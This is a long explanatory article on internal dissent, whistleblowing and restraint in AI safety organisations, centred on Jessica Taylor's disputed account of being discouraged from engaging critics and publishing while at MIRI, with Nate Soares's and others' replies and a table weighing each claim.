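# Dissent and whistleblowing inside AI safety organisations: how leaders handled critics who questioned the mission

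## What counts as dissent, whistleblowing and restraint

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or it acts against its makers' intentions. An AI safety organisation is a body, or a team within an AI company, whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe. Some people working in these organisations have come to think that the central aim was mistaken, that the plan could not work, or that their leaders were not honest about it. Some have said that the leaders then discouraged them from talking to outsiders or publishing, bound them by contract, or dismissed them. The leaders have often given a different account, and much of the evidence is disputed testimony.

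### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history, its staff did mathematical research on how to ensure that a machine more capable than its designers would pursue the goals they intended. In recent years it has turned mainly to trying to persuade the public and governments to halt the development of such machines.

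The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also a Berkeley nonprofit, has run workshops on reasoning and decision-making since 2012. It shared an office and much of its social circle with MIRI. In late 2016, CFAR's leaders said they would direct its work towards AI safety.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and added a commercial arm in 2019. The company as a whole builds and sells AI. Its AI safety organisations are the teams that study and try to control the risks of its models.

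Former OpenAI staff, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and presents itself as a safety company. Its leaders argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those building it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help and whether those abilities could be dangerous. It started as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. AI companies have given it access to some of their models before release.

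### Dissent, exit and voice

Internal dissent is disagreement that a member voices to colleagues or leaders inside the organisation. Kassing (1997), in *Articulating, antagonizing, and displacing*, traces it to feeling apart from one's organisation. An employee sees a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, and says so. *Organizational Dissent*, a university textbook chapter, calls complaints to people who cannot fix the problem, such as the colleague at the next desk, latent dissent. A researcher who tells a friend over lunch that the whole research programme is hopeless has dissented, even if the director never learns of it.

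Employees decide whom to tell about a disagreement partly by how safe they feel. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, summarises research in which people voiced disagreement to their superiors when they held managerial posts, trusted their supervisors and thought their workplace supported free speech. Without those conditions, they were more likely to turn to their peers. An organisation whose staff often complain privately but rarely object formally may therefore have a problem with restraint, although its staff may simply like to complain.

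The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what a dissatisfied member can do. Exit means withdrawing from the relationship, and voice means trying to improve it through communication. A person may do both, as Hirschman (2008) notes in *Exit and voice*. Loyalty, the third term in the title of his 1970 book, is the attachment that keeps someone from leaving at the first disappointment. It can encourage voice, since a member who means to stay has reason to put things right, but it can also lead to keeping quiet. *Dissenting Discourse* (2011) argues that popular and academic debate has reduced the choice to whistleblowing or silence, which hides the other ways employees disagree.

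People in AI safety organisations are often more loyal to the cause of preventing a catastrophe than to their employer. That loyalty can produce fierce critics who want the organisation to pursue its aim better. Someone who has stopped believing in the aim is in a different position, because that belief was what kept them there. Their leaving then seems natural to everyone involved, and a leader can part with them in good faith while losing the one colleague who could explain what is wrong with the plan.

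### Whistleblowing and the mission critic

Research on whistleblowing mostly starts from a definition by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) says that whistleblowing occurs when a current or former member of an organisation discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act on them. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and so has to rely on others. Scholars disagreed at the time about whether complaints made inside the organisation could count. Near and Miceli included them, so whistleblowing overlaps with internal dissent. For example, an engineer who tells the board that a colleague falsified a safety test is both dissenting and whistleblowing.

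De Maria defines a whistleblower more narrowly, as someone who acts wholly or mainly in the public interest, openly discloses significant wrongdoing, and suffers for it. The last condition makes his definition awkward for judging how leaders treat critics, because it would exclude a person whom the leaders thanked. Near and Miceli's model leaves the leaders' response open. An observer first decides whether a practice is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice and then whether to punish the person who reported it.

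Suppose three employees of an AI company go to its board. The first has found that the company lied to a regulator about a security breach, which is a crime. The second believes that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and that the company's tests are too weak to rule this out, though no law requires it to run any. The third thinks the company should stop building the most powerful models, because building them in order to make them safe only speeds up a race that nobody can win safely. She objects to the company's plan rather than to a particular act, which makes her a mission critic, an insider who doubts that the organisation's central aim, plan or main beliefs are right.

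The report of the lie is whistleblowing as Near and Miceli define it, because the lie is illegal and the board can act on the report. The warning about the tests also counts if exposing the public to such a risk is immoral or illegitimate, and official advice to American employers gives this reading some support. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the whistleblower provisions of 22 federal statutes. In its *Recommended Practices for Anti-Retaliation Programs* (2017), OSHA advises employers not to punish people for raising concerns about activities that could harm the public's safety or health. The document creates no legal duties.

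The mission critic fits Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing worst. They use "legitimate" in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, meaning that an organisation's members and society accept its authority to act as it does. A company that lawfully pursues the aim it advertises, with staff and investors who signed up for that aim, passes this test. Near and Miceli don't count suggestions for improving actions that one merely dislikes as whistleblowing, but perhaps as some other form of dissidence. The mission critic also has little to disclose, since the mission is on the company's website and she adds only an argument. There is no obvious person to take that argument to, because a regulator can punish a false statement but usually has no power to rule that a research agenda is futile.

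What counts as "immoral" or "illegitimate" arguably depends on who is judging. Near and Miceli concede this about illegitimacy, giving the example of firms that once required employees to buy their products, a rule that lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept it. If enough staff or citizens came to think that no private company should be allowed to decide to build superhuman AI, an employee who opposed the project might count as a whistleblower, provided she had something to reveal about it. This reasoning doesn't extend to a critic who thinks the mission useless rather than wrong, such as a mathematician who expects that her institute's theorems will never apply to a real system.

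Rebbitt (2013), in *The Dissenting Voice*, uses a broader category, principled dissent, which covers constructive criticism and any effort to protest or change the status quo out of conscientious objection. Whistleblowing is its final step. Criticism of an organisation's mission fits easily into this category, and at least one regulator has procedures for something close to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its staff register views that differ from the agency's positions or plans and have them formally evaluated, as Lochbaum (2018) explains in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Lochbaum concluded from a 100-page study of reprisal inside the agency, by an official who had managed these procedures for years, that a formal route had not removed the fear of reprisal.

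### Retaliation, chilling effects and the forms of restraint

Retaliation is harm done to a person because they dissented or disclosed. OSHA counts as an adverse action anything that could dissuade a reasonable worker from raising a concern or intimidate them into silence. Its examples include firing, demotion, blacklisting, exclusion from training meetings, isolation and mockery. OSHA limits retaliation to cases where the worker's activity is protected by law. The wider definition is more useful for critics of the mission, because the law may not protect them at all, and a leader can retaliate against them without breaking any rule.

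A chilling effect is silence among people who have not been punished but fear they would be for speaking up. It can exist even where investigators find no breach of the rules. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) letter about the University of Missouri's research reactor describes an investigation completed in October 2000. The investigation identified no specific violation of the agency's requirements, but it substantiated that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns with management for fear of retaliation.

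People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of 12,000 randomly chosen federal employees, about 65% of whom responded. About 80% of respondents listed whether reporting would do any good among their two most important considerations, while about 40% listed protection from retaliation. These are self-reported motives from government employees 45 years ago, but they are a reason not to assume that every silence in an AI laboratory comes from fear, since a researcher who expects nothing to change has little reason to speak.

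Restraint is broader than retaliation because it includes anything leaders do beforehand to keep criticism from arising or spreading. Its mildest form is advice, as when a director tells a researcher that meeting a certain critic would be a waste of time, or that a draft would embarrass the institute. Usually the only evidence of such remarks is the two people's memories, and the director may sincerely remember giving friendly advice while the researcher remembers a warning. Restraint can also take the form of social pressure, in which critics stop being invited to things, become the target of jokes, or get a reputation for being difficult. The evidence for social pressure is a pattern of such incidents, which is convincing only when several witnesses describe it without having conferred.

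A rule that managers must approve publications or outside contacts normally exists in writing, though managers may apply it more harshly or more laxly than its text suggests. Restraints imposed by contract are recorded in signed documents. A confidentiality clause forbids a person to reveal specified information, whether or not it is critical, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it reveals no secret. A contract may also forbid the signatory to mention the contract itself, which can keep the best evidence of restraint hidden for years.

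A dismissal leaves a date, a letter and often a stated reason, but these seldom establish the motive. The stated reason may be genuine, or it may be a pretext, given in place of the real one. To tell the two apart, OSHA suggests asking whether the employee's report influenced the decision at all, whether colleagues who did the same thing without raising a concern received the same punishment, and whether a manager with no part in the incident reviewed it. Outsiders can rarely answer these questions without the employer's personnel files.

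The documents are therefore more likely to show formal restraint than informal pressure. A lack of documents is only weak evidence that no informal pressure occurred, and one person's recollection is also weak evidence that it did. Not all restraint is wrong. Near and Miceli accept that an organisation may legitimately act to silence a complaint that its leaders believe is frivolous or invalid, but the leaders who make that judgement are also the people being criticised.

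### What sets AI safety organisations apart

AI safety organisations differ from other employers first in what their leaders believe is at stake, which for some is the survival of humanity. On that view, a careless publication or a public quarrel that delays the right research could do more harm than any injustice to an employee. But a mistaken plan would do just as much harm, so these leaders have an equally strong reason to hear critics out. The stakes alone therefore don't determine how much restraint is reasonable.

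AI companies often have real secrets to protect, which may include the files that make up a trained model, methods that competitors or hostile states want, and test results that could help someone develop a biological weapon. People in the field call true information an infohazard when they think spreading it is likely to cause harm. A leader who withholds information on these grounds may be right, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the information that has to be kept from them.

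Qualified outsiders are scarce because many of the people who can judge whether a safety technique works are employed by a few companies, have recently left them, or hope to join them. Nonprofits in the field have relied heavily on a small number of donors, the largest being Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), and company staff may hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. A critic who falls out with one organisation can reasonably worry about her next grant or job, even if nobody intends to blacklist her.

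Particularly around Berkeley, colleagues have also been friends, partners and housemates, so exit in Hirschman's sense can mean losing a home and a circle of friends as well as a salary. Friends hear candid doubts that no manager would hear, but their accounts can be difficult to use as evidence, because it is hard to tell afterwards whether a remark made in a shared kitchen was an employer's instruction or a friend's opinion.

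### Four invented cases

If a researcher at a nonprofit tells its director that human-level AI is decades away, and that a plan built on its arrival within five years is a mistake, she is dissenting internally. She is also a mission critic, because the timeline is one of the organisation's main beliefs. She is not a whistleblower, because a mistaken forecast is not misconduct. The director does not restrain her by arguing with her and keeping the plan, but he retaliates if he drops her from planning meetings because she keeps raising the point. If she discovered that he was telling donors "five years" while privately expecting thirty, reporting that deception to the nonprofit's board would be whistleblowing.

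Suppose a safety researcher at a company removes code names and technical details from internal test results and sends them to an outside evaluator. If he believes the company is misleading the public about those results, and the evaluator can challenge it, he meets Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing. If he only wants a second opinion on his methods, he is doing what scientists ordinarily do, perhaps without permission. Either way, he may have broken a confidentiality clause despite the redactions, depending on what the clause covers. If the company dismisses him, its treatment of colleagues who shared similar material with friendlier readers is important evidence of whether it was enforcing confidentiality or punishing criticism.

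A third researcher resigns and publishes an essay arguing that her former employer should not be building advanced AI at all. She has combined exit with voice. Former members can be whistleblowers, but if her essay reveals no hidden practice, it is public dissent by a mission critic. If it contains no secrets, a confidentiality clause should not restrict it, but a non-disparagement clause could. The difference between the two clauses matters most in this case.

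Last, an engineer posts the full design of an unreleased model online because he thinks no company should keep such knowledge to itself. His motive may be as principled as the others', and he may well be a mission critic. But he has exposed no wrongdoing, and he has given the design to everyone, including people who would misuse it. Punishing him for that is ordinary enforcement of confidentiality, even if his managers also dislike his opinions. If the design had proved that the company was hiding a dangerous capability, sending the relevant part to a regulator could have been whistleblowing, but posting all of it would still have revealed far more than necessary.

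## Discouraged contact with critics: the dispute over MIRI, 2015 to 2017

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017. She later published two long posts about her time there on LessWrong, a web forum for the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) appeared in October, and *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), which named more people and answered critics of the first post, followed in December. She wrote that people in charge had discouraged her from publishing and saying certain things, and from talking to those who doubted MIRI's outlook. Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director and her manager in 2017, replied point by point. They were arguing about conversations more than four years old with almost no documents, and each warned that memory is fallible.

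Taylor turned down a higher-paid job at Google to join MIRI because she thought that making advanced AI safe mattered more. She counts some of her mathematical work there among her best, and even in the October post she wrote that she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

### Taylor's account

Taylor recalls that early in 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner, and MIRI became much more secretive. Taylor disagreed with them about the forecast and the need for so much secrecy. Both beliefs were central to MIRI's plan, so by then she was questioning its mission.

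According to Taylor's October post, people put a lot of effort into changing her mind. They argued that AI was coming soon and that she endangered the world by talking openly about it, even in the abstract. Someone in the community told her that if she expected AI later, she must think she was a better judge of reasoning than Yudkowsky. Taylor later added that Yudkowsky would strongly disagree with this way of arguing. Beyond these arguments, she describes limits on what researchers could ask, publish and say.

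MIRI told Taylor and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. She was told that such questions might force a colleague with a secret project to reveal that it existed. Researchers were instead to describe their work to Soares, who would put people with similar projects in touch. When Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, someone she does not name discouraged her, saying that a real discussion of the subject among rationalists would make AI come sooner. "Executive people" also discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR.

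In *Occupational Infohazards* she added that people had "systematically discouraged" her from talking with anyone who doubted that MIRI was "for real". This claim matters most to her argument because an employee who wanted a second opinion had to get it from outside. MIRI asked a great deal of its staff and donors based on extraordinary claims about its importance, but the research that might have supported those claims was secret, and so was much of the information needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified.

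Taylor also cites her breakdown in October 2017, some months after she left, as part of this argument. She writes that for over a year people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that an act as small as publishing a blog post could help destroy the world, and that she could rarely discuss this idea freely. She came to believe that she was a danger to everyone, which she regards as a natural extension of what her workplace had taught her to think about. She does not claim that MIRI was the only cause of the breakdown.

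### The comparison with Leverage Research

Taylor wrote because Zoe Curzi had just published an account of her years at Leverage Research, a San Francisco Bay Area group led by Geoff Anders that also had a plan for saving the world. The writer Aella had commented that established rationalist communities have norms that prevent what happened at Leverage. Taylor thought this was plainly false, and compared Curzi's account with her own experience.

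In a passage Taylor quotes, Curzi recalled a supervisor confiding that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. Taylor similarly remembers several people at MIRI saying that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. Curzi also described trainers doing intimate psychological work on people whose funding they controlled. Taylor says something similar happened around MIRI and CFAR, where Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, did much of the psychological work.

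Curzi described an unofficial agreement that people signed on leaving Leverage, promising not to speak badly of it. Nobody pressed Taylor to sign a similar agreement, though she recalls that MIRI had pressured members to sign a non-disclosure agreement years earlier, during a legal dispute. She also found MIRI less demanding of its staff's time. It was clear who belonged to Leverage, whereas CFAR invited various people to its events, and many of the conversations that shaped Taylor's experience included friends who worked for neither MIRI nor CFAR. She concedes that this makes it harder to hold either organisation responsible for what happened.

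### Salamon, Soares and Michael Vassar

Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier, had since become a critic of it. Taylor says that in 2017 he gave her more helpful information than anyone else, chiefly by criticising the ideology of the institution she worked for. He is the only critic she names as one the leaders disliked researchers talking to. A reader asked her for a concrete example of being steered away from a doubter. She replied at length to the reader's other points but did not address that request.

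The most detailed evidence is a remark by Salamon, who, according to the October post, complained that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood her to mean that people would lose the motivation to act if they no longer agreed on who their leaders were. When Taylor published this, Salamon said she had instead been worried about bias, because Vassar's influence led people to lower their opinion of leaders selectively and never to raise it. Taylor added this explanation to the post, but answered that at the time she had taken the main concern to be having a common leadership. In December Taylor added that Salamon had objected to Vassar's criticising people and ideas that the community relied on to coordinate, and had called him "the devil", which Taylor took as hyperbole.

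The two explanations imply different remedies. If Vassar's criticism was one-sided, the remedy was to bring in the other side, and Salamon was making an ordinary objection to a poor argument. If the problem was that he weakened agreement about who should lead, even fair and accurate criticism would have been unwelcome. The phrase about downvoting is consistent with both. Salamon knew her own reasons better than Taylor could, but she gave them years later, when the first explanation had become embarrassing.

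Neither explanation describes an instruction, and Taylor describes what happened in different ways. In the body of the December post, she writes that Salamon "expressed discontent" about Vassar. In one reply to a commenter, she writes that Soares and Salamon had discouraged Vassar from talking to researchers. In her answer to Soares, she writes that Salamon had discouraged researchers from talking with Vassar, and she lists this among her reasons for saying that she was coerced. A manager may reasonably ask a former director to spend less time in the office, but telling an employee whom she may talk to is much more serious, and Taylor gives no date, exact words or second witness for that version.

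Taylor did not say that anyone had announced a ban on talking to Vassar, but a shortened quotation of her reply can easily make it seem that MIRI had such a policy and announced it. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* (2021), a copy of the discussion under the December post, one commenter quotes her with ellipses, so that her statement about Salamon and Vassar is followed directly by her memory of hearing "the policy" at a meeting "in a top-down fashion". In her full reply, that policy is the rule against asking colleagues about their projects.

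Taylor also wrote that Soares had been unhappy about Vassar talking to "his" employees and distracting them. Soares did not recognise this account. He remembered taking a different researcher aside about a visitor, not on the research staff, who spent a lot of time talking in the office. He had asked whether the researcher wanted these conversations or could not find a polite way to leave. The researcher wanted them, and Soares let the matter drop. Taylor then corrected her post, explaining that she had heard about the complaint second-hand, perhaps from Vassar himself, and no longer had strong reason to think Soares had made it.

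Soares did not recall ever discouraging Taylor from engaging with critics. He was confident that he had never told anyone not to talk to someone else, which he would have considered out of line. But he readily admitted that he had little intellectual respect for some of the people she talked to, including Vassar, and that he would have said so if asked. He wrote that he usually added that his own lack of interest was no reason for her to stay away. He said he might also have volunteered, while they were discussing her difficulties at work, that he did not expect long office conversations with Vassar to help her research. He doubted that he had asked Vassar to visit less often, but did not rule it out.

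Soares then considered that Taylor might have feared he would fire her if she kept talking to Vassar all day, and might have heard his scepticism as a threat. He said that if she had stayed and her research had not recovered, he would have fired her at some point for poor performance. He added that he would have thought a recovery somewhat less likely if she kept talking to Vassar, but would happily have let her prove him wrong. Taylor left of her own accord, so his account of what he would have done remains untested.

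This part of Soares's reply supports Taylor more than he may have intended. An employee who knows that her manager is unhappy with her work, and that he thinks little of a critic she keeps seeing, has good reason to see less of the critic. His caveats would not have removed that reason, because she could not know how much her choice of company would affect his next judgement of her research. Soares accepted that his openness may have come across as discouragement, "especially given my position as her employer". He wrote that he had been aware of the pressure and had tried to counteract it, but had clearly failed. Going by both accounts, Taylor probably did feel that contact with Vassar might harm her position at MIRI, though Soares probably never told her to avoid him.

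### The rule against asking about projects

Taylor and Soares agree that MIRI's researchers began keeping some of their work from one another in 2017, the year before MIRI announced that it would not disclose most of its research by default. They disagree about where the restriction came from and how far it went. Taylor says the leaders announced a rule that researchers must not ask about each other's projects.

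Soares, replying under *Occupational Infohazards*, said that this made the arrangement sound far more top-down than it was. He said various researchers had wanted to do private research, and the staff had then argued at length about what counted as private. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction secret, but were less sure about the list of people working on it. If each project decided for itself, a researcher who openly named his collaborators might draw attention to another who would not. Soares remembered telling a group of researchers to stop debating these questions and get back to work, and to come to him if they had trouble. Taylor came to him afterwards with more questions. He recalled telling her to work on what she liked, with whatever privacy she liked, and that anyone who wanted her on a closed project would let her know, perhaps through him. He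 wrote that only the defaults had changed, and that she was still free to publish her own research with his full support.

Taylor had given way over the complaint about Vassar, but she did not give way on this. She said that even if researchers had wanted the privacy, she specifically remembered hearing the rule from above at a meeting. She had thought it bad enough to complain about, and said it might have been changed as a result. She conceded that not everyone remembered the policy, but said that Yudkowsky, in a recent conversation, had not disputed that it had once existed.

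These accounts differ less than they appear to. Soares thought it likely that someone had said, in one of those conversations, that people need not reveal whether they were working on something closed. Asking a colleague "what are you working on?" would then force them either to answer or to reveal by refusing that the work was closed, and the obvious way to avoid this is not to ask. Taylor could have heard that advice as a rule, particularly if the director gave it to a roomful of staff. She remembers objecting, which is some evidence that she understood it as a rule at the time and did not reinterpret it later. It also suggests that a researcher could complain to Soares about a security policy and perhaps get it changed.

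A friend told Taylor that stopping members from talking to each other was a standard tactic of abusive cults. One commenter rejected the comparison, arguing that cults restrict conversation so that members cannot discover that others have been mistreated too, whereas MIRI's rule, even as Taylor described it, covered research projects and left staff free to discuss how the institute treated them. Taylor replied that the two subjects overlapped, because MIRI's research included decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and colleagues discussing it might naturally have discussed whether the secrecy made sense. That is true, but a rule with this side effect is very different from one designed to hide abuse. The likelier harm was that researchers knew less about the institute's work, and so had less information to draw on if they doubted its direction.

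### The forecasting post and the "brand"

Of Taylor's claims, the one about the unpublished forecast has the least support. She does not say who discouraged it, and Soares does not discuss it in his reply, beyond saying generally that she could publish her own research. He did say that discoveries that would make AI more powerful should, as a strong default, stay unpublished. A forecast is not such a discovery, although someone who feared that excitement speeds up AI development might still want to withhold it. Taylor later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

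The claim about the "brand" is better supported, at least in one instance. While Taylor was at MIRI, Soares called the newly founded OpenAI an exciting development in a statement on the institute's blog. Taylor thought this was misleading because he was worried about OpenAI, and she told him so in 2017. By her account, he insisted that it was not a lie, because "excited" could describe the strength of a feeling without implying that the feeling was good.

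Soares gave a similar account in his reply to *Occupational Infohazards*. He said he had felt some real hope about OpenAI, but that what he wrote was lopsided towards that hope. He believed at the time that it was politic to praise a new organisation's good points in public while trying to redirect it in private, and some people were then trying to redirect OpenAI. He had assumed that readers would recognise an official statement as polite and therefore uninformative. By 2021 he thought he had been wrong about this, and wrong to publish anything on MIRI's blog with less than full candour. He thanked Taylor for pointing out the mistake early.

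Taylor told her director that the institute was misleading the public about an AI company. He defended the statement, but four years later he agreed with her. No one stopped her from raising the point or punished her for it. She also makes a wider claim, that executives pressed her not to say things that would damage MIRI's or CFAR's reputation, but she reports no particular conversation to support it. She does say that Salamon often became worried when people discussed ideas that might reflect badly on Salamon or on MIRI's leaders. Taylor quotes a passage Salamon wrote under the October post, saying that at CFAR she had chosen what to say in a way that was "more manipulative than I let on" and had hoarded information to control people. Salamon also said she had not told anyone things she believed false. Her admission concerns CFAR and was not a response to Taylor's claim about pressure from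 executives, but it makes that claim more believable.

Taylor mentions another such pressure, a public post in which Soares, as she read it, discouraged people from accusing others of bad faith. Soares said he had meant that such accusations are usually mistaken and that hostile ones use up goodwill that everyone depends on. He did not object to someone saying that particular observations made her suspect bad faith and asking for an explanation. Taylor thought the post had argued against voicing the suspicion as well as holding it. She recalled that Salamon had once described their main disagreement as whether people should talk about bad faith at all. A norm like the one Soares preferred protects people from careless accusations, but it also puts a heavier burden of proof on critics of leaders than on critics of ideas, because evidence about motives is hard to find.

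### Alexander's rival explanation

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, replied that Taylor's October post had left out the most important fact. He wrote that she had belonged to a circle around Vassar that saw ordinary society as corrupt and conformist and tried to free people from it, partly through punishing conversations. According to Alexander, Vassar had drawn people from the social network around MIRI and CFAR and made them suspicious of both organisations. Alexander thought this linked most of the breakdowns that Taylor had associated with the two organisations, including her own. He said he did not have hard evidence for all of this, and that as a psychiatrist he was obviously biased.

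His comment changed how readers saw the post. According to Taylor, the post's forum score was above 200 before he replied. By December it had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Yudkowsky and others said the post was misleading because it left out Vassar's part.

If Alexander was right, discouraging contact with Vassar might have been kind, because a director who believes that a visitor is harming her colleagues has good reason to warn them, whatever the visitor thinks of the institute. One commenter raised this possibility in December. But Taylor remembered Salamon worrying about leadership, Salamon said that she had worried about bias, and Soares doubted that the conversations would lead to good research. None of them gave concern for anyone's health as a reason for the remarks. The cause of Taylor's breakdown also doesn't settle whether MIRI had a rule about projects or whether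 anyone discouraged her forecast. Alexander's argument mainly affects how far to trust Taylor's account, since she was close to Vassar and went through a crisis soon after the events.

Taylor answered him in December. She wrote that she had already felt people around her were acting harmfully before she talked much with Vassar, and that discussing it with him was a relief. She added that others who had been through breakdowns and knew Vassar well had said he was not the main cause, and that at least two former MIRI employees had suffered breakdowns without much contact with him. In a guess she called highly uncertain, she wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her own breakdown than Vassar had, though she thought the situation mattered more than any individual. She also admitted that a suggestion Vassar made during the crisis had made things worse, which one commenter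 counted against her defence of him.

Taylor had read one passage by Alexander as saying that talk of certain unusual ideas was itself a psychiatric emergency. Alexander explained that he had meant only that such talk could be a symptom of one, and Taylor marked her answer to that passage as questionable.

### Inferences presented as facts

Duncan Sabien, who worked in operations and communications at MIRI in 2021, objected less to Taylor's conclusions than to how she presented them. He had not overlapped with her, and he was not speaking for the institute. He thought the line "I was coerced" in her summary was a strong statement of fact that did not say who had coerced her or how. He complained that she put claims side by side as though one proved the other, and that she treated MIRI and CFAR as one body when they had separate staff and cultures. He pointed out that she first reported a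 rumour about MIRI's predecessor as something one person had told her, and later wrote as if the discussions it described had certainly taken place. After reading the summary and then the full post, he found that most of his objections still held.

Several of these criticisms apply to the claims about restraint. Taylor often says that she "was told" or "was discouraged" without saying by whom, so no particular person can confirm or deny it. Another commenter listed places in *Occupational Infohazards* where she seemed to report an inference about other people's motives as an event. Sabien, who thought Taylor had twice mischaracterised his comments, concluded that whenever she summarised someone's words instead of quoting them, the speaker had probably meant something else.

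Taylor wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available, had refused to explain them because that would be dangerous, and had encouraged her to work out a design herself. She took this as a sign that MIRI claimed secret knowledge. Soares thought she had combined two different remarks. When she argued that AI would not arrive in their lifetimes, he had answered in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing ideas were already published. He had also recommended for years that researchers try every six months or so to sketch a program for a safe AI, to find out exactly where they were confused. He had never believed that she could design a working one, and he apologised for the miscommunication. Taylor amended the post but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

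It probably had been, given what she knew. The episode also bears on the claims about critics, because if Taylor could hear a routine exercise as a demand for dangerous knowledge, she could also have heard a low opinion of Vassar as an order to avoid him. Soares, writing in 2021, inferred what he must have said from what he would normally say. That method tends to make him look like a reasonable manager, whether or not he was one at the time.

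Taylor told Sabien that he had put her in a double bind, calling her claims misleading when she stated them briefly and accusing her of burying readers in text when she explained them at length. Another reader agreed that a summary cannot contain all the evidence for its claims. Sabien replied that he wanted her to separate her observations from her conclusions, which some of his suggested rewrites did in fewer words than she had used. Taylor felt that people were paying far more attention to her rhetoric than to what she was describing. A commenter named Raemon thought that Taylor seemed to be smuggling in assumptions, but that her critics were also being defensive and sometimes unfair. He thought someone already worried about her surroundings would naturally see that unfairness as confirming her worries.

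She openly acknowledged weaknesses in her testimony. Vassar was a friend, and wanting to stop people from singling him out had probably made her write more like a lawyer. She had also included text by others without checking it as strictly as her own. She could not have written the opening paragraph of the summary herself, because she had trouble following it even as her co-writer said it aloud. She kept it because it seemed true on reflection, even if it was hard to prove. That paragraph contains the statements that she was coerced and that people discouraged her from engaging with critics of MIRI's outlook. She said Vassar had not prompted her to write the post and had only left a few comments on the draft.

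When Soares pressed her on the word "coerced", she said she was not accusing him of coercing her on purpose. She said she had been more afraid than the facts warranted, and that part of the pressure was economic, of the kind she would expect at most companies. She guessed that she had been less coerced than other researchers, because she criticised MIRI's ideology more than they did.

Sabien, who spent six years first at CFAR and then at MIRI, wrote that his experience had been very unlike Taylor's, but that this did not make hers false. He had held a fairly secure position at CFAR during most of the period she described, and people in secure positions may not notice pressure that falls on others. A commenter in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* shared Taylor's sense that MIRI had changed substantially around 2017 and that something important had been lost, though this commenter expected AI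 much sooner than she did. Taylor reported that a more recent former employee also thought MIRI was acting against its original mission. These accounts do not confirm that anyone discouraged contact with critics.

Taylor still felt some risk in speaking in 2021. A relative had warned her that the December post would burn bridges. She also wrote that, according to a representative of an organisation that passes on grants, her research group was more likely to get money if she published fewer "accusatory" posts, though she wasn't sure she believed this. Before posting a critical reply, Soares asked whether she minded, and she thanked him for not trying to discourage people from criticising a former employer.

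In the table, "agreed" means that Taylor and the person concerned both accept the substance of the claim, "disputed" means that someone with direct knowledge contests it, and "uncorroborated" means that Taylor is the only source for it.

| Claim | Standing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soares had little intellectual respect for Vassar and would say so | Agreed | Soares says so himself |
| MIRI's leaders discouraged Taylor from engaging with critics | Disputed | Soares recalls no such thing, but accepts that she may have heard his opinions as discouragement |
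| Salamon objected to Vassar's influence on a MIRI colleague's view of Yudkowsky | Agreed; the reason is disputed | Taylor recalls a worry about common leadership, Salamon a worry about bias |
| Salamon discouraged researchers from talking with Vassar | Uncorroborated | Taylor's memory, in wording that varies |
| Soares complained that Vassar was distracting his employees | Disputed; Taylor no longer relies on it | Taylor heard it second-hand, and Soares remembers an incident involving other people |
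| Leaders announced a rule against asking colleagues about their projects | Disputed | Taylor remembers a meeting, Soares a discussion that researchers had started |
| Someone discouraged Taylor from publishing a forecast of when AI would arrive | Uncorroborated | Taylor's memory; she names nobody |
| Executives discouraged remarks that would harm the "brand" | Uncorroborated | Taylor's memory, with some indirect support from Salamon's comments about CFAR |
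| MIRI's statement about OpenAI was less than candid, and Taylor objected to it early | Agreed | Soares later called the statement a mistake |
| Vassar's circle was the main cause of Taylor's breakdown | Disputed | Alexander's argument, which Taylor rejects |

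## Discouraged publication: danger, reputation and funding as reasons

Taylor says that someone discouraged her from publishing a forecast because discussing the subject would make AI come sooner, and that executives wanted her to protect MIRI's "brand". The first concern was that readers might act on the information, and the second was that they might think less of the institute. A leader can sincerely hold both concerns and may not separate them, but they apply to different kinds of writing and justify different amounts of silence.

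### The argument from danger

The argument from danger is that some discoveries that would help make AI safe would also help someone build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. On this view, researchers are poor judges of which discoveries these are, and nobody can take back a paper once others have read it, so a safety organisation should keep its findings to itself unless it has a particular reason to release them.

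MIRI (2018) made a detailed case of this kind when it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected benefit to safety. Soares signed the announcement, which several colleagues helped write. He cautioned that he was describing what he believed, not offering an argument that would lead any rational person to the same policy.

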